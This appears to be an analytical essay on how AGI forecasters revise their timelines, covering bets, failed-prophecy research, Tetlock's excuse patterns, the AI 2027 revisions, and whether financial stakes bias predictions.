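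Patel was among those who revised their forecasts, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he defended his new view that superintelligence will arrive by 2030. He says he had spent the previous year and a half as one of the main people arguing that AI models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He stands by that argument and still thinks people are wrong to conclude that a system like GPT-6 can already do all office work. Keeping an old argument while changing the date probably makes it easier to revise a forecast, and it can be reasonable if the argument was about current models.

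In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of these revisions, but thought many came from people who should have changed their minds months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI described their own pace. Lock-in could explain the delay if forecasters were waiting for an event that would make revising respectable. They may also have trusted METR but distrusted the companies' statements, which is sensible when the companies have products to sell. Or they may have deferred to the first people who revised. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing what the forecasters privately believed in October.

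Some people revised in the other direction. Karthik Tadepalli, a blogger, had written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings and showed that they would make sense if AI made each researcher seven times as fast. By 22 November, in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) was increasingly uncomfortable with the position he had endorsed. He had since worked out that, if AI sped up researchers that much, Anthropic would rather fire 98% of them than give up its best models, which he found hard to believe. OpenAI's researchers had answered a similar question, and their answers implied that AI made them only about 1.3 times as fast.

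Tadepalli reversed a public position within weeks, while most of the people around him were moving the other way. He also called other people's revisions "suspiciously asymmetric". His case suggests that putting a position in writing need not make it much harder to abandon, at least when the position is recent and the author can blame a specific calculation.

### What Kokotajlo and Erdil still disagree about

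In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Patel writes that Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil agreed on much more than he had expected when he brought them together in late November. They disagreed mainly about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%, and Erdil at 10–20%.

Kokotajlo and Erdil still sound far apart when each gives a single date. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. But Erdil's previous date, 2045, was for remote work alone, so if "full automation" includes physical work, his forecast has moved by more than five years. Kokotajlo's date has also moved several times. Erdil has since joined Google DeepMind, so his stake changed along with the evidence, and nobody can tell from his date which change mattered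 more.

The remaining disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil is mostly about whether progress will accelerate a lot once AI fully automates AI research. Kokotajlo thinks it probably will. Erdil doubts that AIs could keep finding much better ways to use a fixed supply of computing power and data, and thinks it is too early to pause AI development. Both think that even a 20% chance calls for a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty on superintelligence.

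Erdil and Kokotajlo gave each other clearly different probabilities, although two people talking politely in front of an audience may exaggerate how much they agree. Kokotajlo also objected when Patel introduced him as someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. He said he expects humans to lose control unless the companies slow down substantially, which is a different claim. Well-known forecasters may have to defend a cruder position than the one they hold, and correcting it can look like backing down.

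### Bets

Kokotajlo and Erdil could turn their disagreement into a bet. Suppose Kokotajlo pays Erdil $35 now, and Erdil promises him $100 if an intelligence explosion happens before 2029. If Kokotajlo thinks the probability is 50% and Erdil thinks it is 20%, each expects to gain $15 on average. They would have to agree beforehand on what counts as an explosion, which would make it much harder for the loser to reinterpret the forecast later. However, Kokotajlo might have little use for $100 after an intelligence explosion.

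In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky solved a similar problem by having Caplan, the sceptic, pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030.

These terms tell us less about Yudkowsky's beliefs than one might think. If the world survives, he will have borrowed $100 for 13 years at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Suppose he could otherwise have borrowed at 2% above inflation. Then he breaks even when p, his probability that the world ends this way, satisfies:

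200 × (1 − p) = 100 × 1.02^13, which gives p = 35%

So he would have had a financial reason to accept at any probability above 35%, and someone with more expensive debts could have accepted at a lower probability.

A bet can also make it harder for people to change their minds. The sum Caplan and Yudkowsky bet is too small to influence anyone much, but the publicity could, because the bet gives each man's critics a date on which they can declare victory. People with larger sums at stake would have a reason to argue about the wording. A bet records what people believed when they made it, so an observer in 2026 learns little from this one about what Caplan and Yudkowsky think now.

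Forecasters who have bet on their predictions can remove the financial incentive to defend them by betting the other way. Suppose a forecaster has staked $10,000 at even odds on AGI arriving by 2030, and that she and a prediction market now both put the chance at 30%. If she does nothing, she will lose $4,000 on average. She could instead spend $14,000 on market contracts that pay $20,000 if AGI does not arrive by then. She would have spent $24,000 in total and would collect $20,000 either way, for a certain loss of $4,000. Ignoring fees, her expected loss would be the same, but her finances would no longer depend on whether AGI arrives by 2030. If she published the second bet, her audience would also learn that she had changed her mind.

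## What do forecasters do when a predicted date passes?

Most people who give a date for AGI have no money at stake. If the date passes without AGI, they lose some credibility, and how much depends partly on what they say next. A famous social psychology study, which appears to have misreported what happened, suggests that they will become more convinced than before.

### The flood that never came

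*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a group led by Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that aliens sent her messages. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. Neither happened. According to the book, the believers had made little effort to win converts before then, but afterwards they became more certain and sought publicity. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with events. Someone who has given up a job for a prophecy can ease the discomfort by persuading others to believe it too. If he was right, a missed AGI date should make the people who believed in it try harder to persuade others.

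In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew they were false. Martin and her main followers, the physician Charles Laughead and his wife Lillian, had spread her message for months before the date through magazines, letters to editors and plans for a book. The psychologists also treated similar events differently. They counted a conversation of more than an hour with a cemetery plot salesman in early December as part of a quiet period, but counted a similar one with an air force sergeant on 18 December as recruitment.

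The researchers helped to cause the behaviour they reported. Martin's group regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority. After the saucers failed to appear, he told Charles Laughead that he was struggling with his faith and asked for help. Laughead gave a speech in which he said "I can't afford to doubt", and Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin, who had been in despair, then wrote down a new message that the group's goodness had prevented the flood.

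The group soon dissolved. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and the 24 volumes of her later teachings neither describe nor defend the prediction. Researchers who studied other groups after failed prophecies generally found less conviction or less recruiting. Kelly also points out that surviving groups are easier to find and study than those that collapse. One influential review listed five groups as survivors, but two had fallen apart immediately.

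Some of Kelly's evidence is that people stopped mentioning the prediction, which they could have done while still believing it. Martin and the Laugheads also gave up the date but went on believing in aliens and psychic messages. Their response is probably a better guide to what AGI forecasters will do than the original story. It may also be reasonable for someone who expected AGI by 2025 to drop that date and still expect AGI soon, because AI has improved a great deal in ways that anyone can measure, while the evidence for the saucers never got any better.

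### Seven defences

Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting predictions from more than 280 political experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he reported that experts whose predictions had failed usually changed their minds less than their own earlier statements implied they should, and defended themselves instead. For example, some who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power argued that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded.

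Tetlock listed seven such defences. The invented examples here show that they work as well for sceptics as for people who expect AGI soon.

| Defence | AGI fails to arrive by the predicted year | AI does something early that a sceptic called distant |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions weren't met | "I assumed that nobody would restrict chips." | "I meant without human guidance." |
| Something unexpected intervened | "A war cut off the supply of chips." | "Investors spent an absurd amount of money." |
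| I was almost right | "It can do nine jobs out of ten." | "It only just worked, after thousands of attempts." |
| I was off on timing | "It will be here in two years." | "Progress will stop at the next obstacle." |
| Nobody can predict such things | "Inventions don't follow a schedule." | "Breakthroughs are mostly luck." |
| It was the right mistake | "We were better off preparing too early." | "We were better off resisting the hype." |
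| Unlikely things happen | "I only said 60%." | "I never said it was impossible." |

Any of these defences can be true. A war, for example, could cut off the supply of chips. Tetlock was suspicious because experts used the defences unevenly. Those who had been wrong often said that they had almost been right, but experts whose forecasts had come true seldom said that they had almost been wrong.

A defence is more convincing if the forecaster stated it in advance, as someone does who publishes a 60% probability. It also helps if she changes her next forecast by a sensible amount. The invented forecaster from the start of this report, whose median was 2030, gave AGI a 23% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If 2027 ends without AGI and she learns nothing else, she should spread her belief over the remaining 77%. Her new median is the point at which her old cumulative probability reaches:

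23% + 77% / 2 = 61.5%

She gave 53% by the end of 2030 and another 20% for 2031 to 2035. If she spreads that 20% evenly, she reaches 61.5%, her new median, early in 2033. Her median should therefore move back by about three years even though nothing surprising has happened, and a critic would be wrong to accuse her of changing the date to save face. If she still said 2030, she would need to cite unexpected good news about AI progress.

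### Is AGI always 20 years away?

According to an old joke, AGI is always 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this idea on a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, 95 of which included a date. A date 15 to 25 years off would be convenient for a researcher because it is near enough to make the work seem relevant but too far away to be proved wrong during the researcher's career.

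The researchers classed 62 of the 95 predictions as expert. Of these, 21 (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, compared with 13 of the other 33 (39%). The researchers called this weak evidence that experts prefer dates in that range. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the claim that people expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of the predictor's expected death. AI Impacts (2015) later found almost no correlation (−0.017) between a person's age and how far away they thought AI was. If hope of escaping death strongly influenced the dates, older people should have given nearer ones.

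The comparison between experts and others was wrong, however. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. It recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person was an expert, and some people, such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil, appeared on both sides. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. Armstrong then repeated the analysis with better categories and a slightly wider range of 10 to 25 years:

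| Group | Predictions 10 to 25 years ahead | Predictions more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The cluster remained after the correction and was strongest among AGI researchers, who gain most from a date that is near but not too near. But selection could also explain this, because the data are limited and come from people who chose to speak in public. The method of converting each prediction to a single year also matters. Armstrong took the midpoint of any range, so "within 100 years" could become 50 years while "in about 100 years" stayed at 100.

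Early AI researchers' reputation for wild optimism may also be based on too few of them. The dataset has only six very early statements, and all of them put AI less than 30 years away. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares these with a survey of 63 researchers that the British AI pioneer Donald Michie ran in the early 1970s. Michie's respondents were less optimistic than the six statements, and apparently not much more optimistic than researchers in modern surveys, though he seems to have offered them no options between 20 and 50 years.

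A forecaster can honestly say every year that AGI is about 20 years away. Suppose she gives AGI a 3.5% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after n years is 0.965^n, which falls to one half when n is about 19.5. As long as she keeps that 3.5%, her median forecast will stay about 20 years away until AGI arrives. After several decades without AGI, she should begin to wonder whether 3.5% was too high, unless progress has given her a reason to keep it or raise it.

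Many of the predictions haven't come due yet. Anyone who said "20 years" in 2010 was predicting 2030, which now looks like a respectable guess. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished between progress that comes from steady work, which people predict fairly well, and progress that needs a new insight, which they don't. Their example of an unpredictable insight was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which came in November 2026 with AI's help.

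### Three executives whose dates came due

In April 2024 Elon Musk, who runs an AI company, guessed that AI "smarter than any one human" would exist around the end of 2025 (Morris, 2024, *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*). The date passed without such a system. In January 2026 he told an audience in Davos that it might arrive by the end of that year and would come "no later than next year", according to NDTV. On 31 August he posted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. In September he said AI would surpass people in every field by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest (Jin, 2026, *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*).

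Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, complained that Musk had quietly moved the date from 2025 to 2027. Marcus had offered Musk a million-dollar bet both times and says he got no answer. The two predictions aren't quite the same, because the August one covers everything except physical work. Still, Musk made them nearly 29 months apart and moved the date by 24 months, so his predictions put superhuman AI only about five months closer. His August post doesn't mention the earlier date or explain the change. He may be right about 2027, but his record of moving the date gives no reason to expect it.

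Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his January 2025 essay *Reflections* that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. In June, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that agents able to do real cognitive work had arrived. He was partly right, since agents had joined the workforce in programming, though much less clearly elsewhere. Anthropic's coding agent was earning revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year by September. But Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, note that OpenAI's general-purpose agent, released in July, struggled to find users. The words "first" and "might" also made Altman's forecast hard to fail.

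Dario Amodei made a bolder forecast in March 2025, when he told the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. The first deadline passed in September. In October he said the prediction had come true at Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. Most listeners in March had probably taken him to mean code in general, so he was defending a narrower claim than they had heard.

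According to Anthropic's filing for investors, Claude wrote over 90% of the code that the company added in September 2026. This supports the narrower claim, but a year after the deadline. It suggests that Amodei was much closer to the truth than anyone who thought in March 2025 that such a share was decades away. The figure doesn't show whether he was right about Anthropic in October 2025, and it doesn't cover other companies.

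All three men run companies that benefit from excitement about AI, but some of their predictions are easier to check than others. Amodei gave a number and a deadline, so outsiders could work out how late his prediction was and for which groups, which they can't do with a prediction of AI "smarter than any one human".

### How *AI 2027* has moved

The best-documented case is *AI 2027*, because its authors keep publishing their revisions. In the scenario, published in April 2025, AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027, the year its authors considered most likely. By the end of 2025 they were giving later dates, and over the following year they moved back to 2027. The medians in this table are for the automated coder, except in the last row.

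| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Pace of progress compared with the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | About 65% (graded in February 2026) |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | About 65% |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | 70–90% |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | Same | Five months ahead on one measure |

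For the February grading, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared each numerical prediction for 2025 with what had happened. They had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue reached a rate of about $20 billion a year, slightly above the $18 billion they had predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than they had predicted.

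The forecasters calculated their scenario's accuracy in two ways. Averaging over categories of prediction put progress at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75% to 84%. They used the lower figure in their headline result because they thought the first method was sounder, although the second would have given them a better grade. They also acknowledged an error in a graph published with the scenario. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI could do was at 104% of the pace their model had actually implied, but only 66% of the pace shown on the graph, and they reported both figures. In July, after more data came in, they raised the overall figure to about 75%.

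Their judgment that most of the scenario's descriptive predictions were on pace is weaker evidence, because they were grading their own predictions and descriptive predictions can be graded generously.

The AI Futures Project gave several reasons for the earlier dates in April. METR had improved its measurements, and new models had continued the fast trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore cut their estimates of how long that length takes to double from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo also judged that an automated coder would need to handle one-year tasks rather than three-year tasks, because he was impressed by a new Anthropic model. Going from one year to three takes 1.6 doublings, or more than six months at his new rate. That judgement could therefore account for about a third of the year and a half by which his median moved.

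By August they had a second method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo thought that AI already made programmers twice as fast, that the excess over one doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20. The time left is then:

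5 × log₂[(20 − 1) / (2 − 1)] = 21 months

That gives May 2028. The full model accounts for more than this, and he combined it with other methods to reach an overall median of November 2027. The group became somewhat more confident because the methods agreed, though the same people had chosen the inputs to all of them.

Three months later, Lifland and colleagues were badly surprised when they calculated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its pace without AI. Even in Kokotajlo's August forecast, the most aggressive of the three, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. The group wrote that their model had been wrong and began looking for the reason. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

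The *AI 2027* forecasters' behaviour looks much more like calibration than excuse-making. They graded themselves before the main date arrived, published a result that critics could use against them, and moved their dates later when progress disappointed them and earlier when it didn't. Someone protecting the reputation of *AI 2027* would be unlikely to have spent the winter of 2025 telling people that 2027 was probably too early. As with Cotra's revisions, three moves in a row towards earlier dates could mean that they reacted too slowly to the news, but a run that short could also be luck.

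There are two reasons to be more cautious about the claim to be five months ahead of the scenario. It concerns only one measure, the acceleration due to AI, while the February grade averaged many. It also depends on METR's estimate of Anthropic's overall pace, which could have been anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

The other problem is that the November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, while its authors are calling for one. If governments or companies do slow down and 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, the authors could say that their condition wasn't met. That would be a fair defence, because they stated the condition in advance, but nobody could then tell whether the forecast had been right. They could prevent a later argument by specifying now how large a slowdown would count as substantial.

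### When AI arrives before a sceptic's date

People who expect AGI soon are more likely to be proved wrong by a passing date. Anyone can check at the end of 2027 whether a forecast for 2027 came true. Someone who says "not before 2060" can't be proved wrong that way for decades, and looks wrong only when AI does something they had called distant. Even then, a critic has to find the old statement, which often has no year in it.

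Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, has responded to such surprises in two ways. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it preferred to talk about poetry. In 1996, after the computer Deep Blue won a game against Garry Kasparov, he told The New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. In 2023, after using the latest language models, he conceded far more, saying in an interview that he had expected machines to rival human intelligence only in the very distant future and that some of his core beliefs were collapsing.

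His first response, once a machine played chess well, was to redefine general intelligence so that chess no longer counted as a sign of it. But he was right about Deep Blue, which could only play chess. A sceptic who redefines intelligence after a surprise may have learned something about the task. If the sceptic does this repeatedly and never moves the date for AGI, the redefinition becomes an excuse. The sceptic is then changing the definition to protect a conclusion, as Musk does by changing his dates.

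Sceptics can guard against this by committing themselves beforehand, as Marcus did when he called mathematics a special case before AI succeeded at it. At the end of 2024 he also proposed ten challenges in an exchange with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Ordinary people could complete some of the challenges, while others require exceptional ability. If AI completes most of them in time, it will be hard for him to say that they were the wrong challenges.

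Silence leaves nothing to quote, so it is much harder to study than redefinition or concession. A researcher could collect published statements that AI would not prove a major mathematical conjecture for decades, and count how many of the people who made them mentioned those statements after November 2026. To be fair, the researcher would have to do the same for everyone who had predicted AGI by 2025. Nobody seems to have tried this. Some people who say nothing may have changed their minds in private. The large shift in AI researchers' dates for HLMI came in a survey, where nobody had to publicly admit a mistake.

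If AI reaches a milestone that a sceptic gave a low probability, she can reasonably reply that unlikely things happen, but this defence gets weaker each time she uses it. Suppose she gave each of ten milestones a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, and four of them did. If the milestones were independent, the chance of four or more arriving would be about one in a thousand. But they aren't independent, because faster progress makes all of them arrive sooner. She may therefore have made one large mistake about the speed of progress instead of four small ones. If so, she should also move her dates for the other six milestones earlier.

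## Have forecasters with a stake been less accurate, and how far should a stake count?

If money or group loyalty makes people expect AGI too soon, the people who gain most from early dates should also have expected too much of AI in recent years. Nobody can check their AGI dates yet, but many of them have also forecast things like test scores and company revenue a year or two ahead, and a good number of those forecasts can now be checked.

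### Eighteen months of forecasts

In October 2026, Todd compared forecasts with actual AI progress over the previous 18 months and concluded that almost everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, and AI experts underestimated it less. For the most part, only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd estimated that someone who heard a leader promise something in six months and assumed it would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

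These are some of his comparisons, along with one from the LEAP panel. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Todd, August 2025: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time (METR) | LEAP medians, spring 2026: 3 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
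| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was higher than most people's, and AI still came close to his 2030 figure more than three years early. Even *AI 2027* forecast far too little revenue, though overall progress was slower than in the scenario. The only forecast Todd thinks may prove too high is his own median of $225 billion for the revenue of all frontier companies by the end of 2026.

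The METR forecasts became outdated almost at once. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the record was 1.5 hours when the LEAP survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's median forecast for the end of the year and was close to the median forecasts of the experts and superforecasters.

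Todd's ranking counts against the idea that a financial stake makes forecasts wildly early. Company leaders erred in the direction of their interests, but people with much less to gain erred further in the other direction. But the ranking also follows how close each group is to the technology. Leaders see unreleased models, experts read the research, and most of the public does neither. A leader could be strongly biased towards early dates and still be more accurate than a superforecaster because the leader knows more.

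Well-informed forecasters without a stake may become even harder to find. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, and 17 expected companies or governments to keep more of the AI systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If those 17 are right, the people with the best evidence will increasingly be people with shares or a salary at stake.

A fairer test would compare people who are about equally knowledgeable but expect AGI at different times. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* comes close. It analyses a survey in which 421 people, recruited mainly through a newsletter and posts on X, forecast AI progress during 2025. The half who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Those who expected HLMI later scored slightly better,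 but if the groups were equally good, a difference at least that large would still appear by chance 39% of the time.

The respondents' median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly close. They expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. They were seven points too high on a test of fixing software problems and 20 points too low on a set of cybersecurity tasks. Their worst miss was on revenue, where they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning at a combined rate of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual rate was $30.4 billion. If enthusiasm had biased them, they should have overestimated revenue.

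They did overestimate how much the public would worry. The median respondent thought 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. One would expect this mistake from people who think about AI all day and mostly talk to others who do, although Epoch AI suspects that many respondents picked a round number. Epoch AI wrote the analysis with the AI Futures Project, which is known for predicting early AGI dates, but the outcomes are public and the result favors neither side.

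### A proof expected in 2054

AI's progress in mathematics surprised people in every community. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. Todd dates the first success to September 2026, when AI solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven.

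The researchers' date was therefore 28 years too late. It was also later than the date given in 2023, when respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues expected such a solution in 27 years, or around 2050. The change may not mean much, because only about 250 people answered each question of this kind in 2023, and the samples and calculations may have differed.

A median of 2054 does not mean the researchers thought an early proof was impossible. If someone gives an event the same chance every year and a median 30 years away, the chance that it happens within the first two years is:

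1 − 0.5^(2/30) = 4.5%

Events with a 4.5% chance do happen, and some respondents must have given higher odds. Experts on the LEAP panel were already divided in 2025. Sarma and colleagues note that a quarter of them gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%.

The late date is more likely to have come from something none of the forecasters knew than from academic caution, because Todd, who had the opposite stake, made nearly the same mistake. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by December 2027. He had thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas.

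The order of events was also surprising. In the 2023 survey, the researchers' combined forecasts had machines outdoing human workers at every task (HLMI) by 2047, three years before solving a Millennium problem. But the proof came first. We can't tell from the proof alone whether everything will arrive sooner than the researchers thought, in which case they should also move their HLMI date much earlier, or whether mathematics is easier for AI, relative to other work, than they thought, as Marcus argued before the proof.

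### Why the record is thin

Todd's scoring covers a handful of questions whose answers are closely related. A better model does better on mathematics, programming and long software tasks, and attracts more customers. Five misses in the same direction may therefore amount to one or two independent mistakes about the speed of progress.

The scoring also covers a single period of fast progress. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that had begun the year before would last. Todd's forecasts often fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was a sensible hedge but turned out too low because the new trend continued. If progress had returned to the old trend, the superforecasters would have looked better than the company leaders, even though everyone's motives and evidence would have been the same.

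An older comparison gave a different result. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found that by 2023, the AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. Only one milestone, beating people at the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the ranges they were 90% sure of, because AI had not yet done it. So AI researchers have not always underestimated the pace of progress, and we shouldn't assume they will underestimate it over the next ten years.

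Forecasts of benchmarks and revenue also don't directly test beliefs about when AGI will arrive. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now. The benchmark and revenue results don't count against someone who expects AGI in 2060 because they think businesses will take decades to reorganise. Epoch AI quotes Patel's remark that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the rate people with long timelines predict. The revenue figures are some evidence against the second half of that remark, since customers presumably pay for things they find useful.

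Todd, who scored the forecasts, has a stake too. He co-founded 80,000 Hours, which has based its strategy on the possibility that AGI arrives by 2030, and he writes a newsletter about AGI. He admits that he was not bullish enough, but that admission is easy for someone in his position to make. He also chose which forecasts to compare. But he published his own numbers beside the outcomes, and readers can check the FrontierMath scores and company revenues for themselves.

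AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) rates some of the same people much more harshly. It collects what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five of them and counted four as missed, including predictions by Amodei, Altman and Musk. The site is anonymous and five predictions are very few, but its results differ from Todd's mainly because of the scoring method. Yes-or-no scoring counts a forecast that comes true six months late as a complete miss, while scoring by years of error would rate it far better than one that comes true 28 years early.

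### What a motive does to a claim

A forecaster's stake would not matter if people could check claims about AGI for themselves. When Alpöge announced his proof, Anthropic, his employer, had been marketing its shares for ten days and stood to gain a great deal from the publicity. Nobody needed to allow for that, because a proof's validity does not depend on its author's wealth, loyalty or vanity. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes his own checks, which also found no errors.

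Listeners have to rely partly on the judgement of the person who gives a date for AGI. That person's motive therefore changes how much listeners can learn from the date, though it doesn't show that the date is wrong.

Suppose that a reader thinks there is a 30% chance of AGI by 2035 and asks a neutral expert whether it will arrive by then. If it will, the expert says "soon" 80% of the time. If it won't, the expert says "soon" only 20% of the time. After hearing "soon", the reader's estimate should be:

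0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%

Now suppose that the reader asks an executive who gains from early dates. The executive says "soon" 95% of the time if AGI will arrive by 2035, and 60% of the time if it won't. The same answer now supports a much smaller increase:

0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 40%

The executive's "soon" is still evidence, since he says it more often when it is true. But he would quite likely have said it anyway. For the same reason, "not soon" from him is worth more than "not soon" from the neutral expert:

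| Who answers | Reader's estimate after "soon" | Reader's estimate after "not soon" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral expert | 63% | 10% |
| Executive who gains from early dates | 40% | 5% |

So a reader who knows about the executive's shares should still take his forecast into account. A reader who ignored it would stay at 30% even if he said AGI was far off, which is the most informative thing he could say.

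### The same discount for both sides

People usually apply this kind of reasoning only to their opponents, but academics may also have a reason to lean one way. A professor who remembers the AI winters has more to fear from wrongly predicting that AGI will arrive soon than from wrongly predicting that it won't. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) links the AI winters to academics' dislike of speculation.

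A hypothetical professor has the opposite bias to the executive's. She says "not soon" 95% of the time if AGI won't arrive by 2035, and 60% of the time if it will. The reader hears "soon" from the executive and "not soon" from her, and neither has copied the other. If the reader allows for both biases, the two answers cancel and the estimate stays at 30%. If the reader allows only for the executive's bias and treats the professor as neutral, the estimate falls to about 15%. If the reader allows only for hers, it rises to 52%. The reader can therefore move the estimate between 15% and 52% on the same evidence by choosing whose bias to allow for.

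Superforecasters also have a stake, at least when the question is whether AI will replace them. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey on when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that the summary differed greatly from the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so a reader who discounts Amodei on cures for disease should discount this objection as well. But readers can check the objection by comparing the summary with the report, and later results gave some support to both sides. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of a team of the ten best AI forecasters, a difference that was not statistically significant. A year earlier the gap had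 been 20 points. Still, four of the ten professionals individually beat every individual AI.

Allowing for motives on both sides also requires some idea of how large the biases are. The example assumed, without evidence, that the executive says "soon" 60% of the time when it is false. If the right figure is 30%, his "soon" should raise the reader's estimate to 58%, nearly as much as a neutral expert's would. If it is 90%, the estimate should barely move, to 31%. Proof that the executive owns shares shows which way he might lean, but not whether the figure is 30% or 90%. Taylor's essay on the incentives behind early dates left out the size of the bias, as do most accusations that professors are protecting their careers.

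Forecasters' track records can show roughly how much to adjust their forecasts. Todd's rule is to read a company leader's "six months" as six to 18 months, a much smaller discount than many critics would apply. By the same logic, readers should move superforecasters' and AI researchers' forecasts of AI's abilities earlier, because their past forecasts were too late. However, both corrections come from forecasts one or two years ahead, and a person's bias about next year's benchmarks may differ greatly from their bias about AGI.

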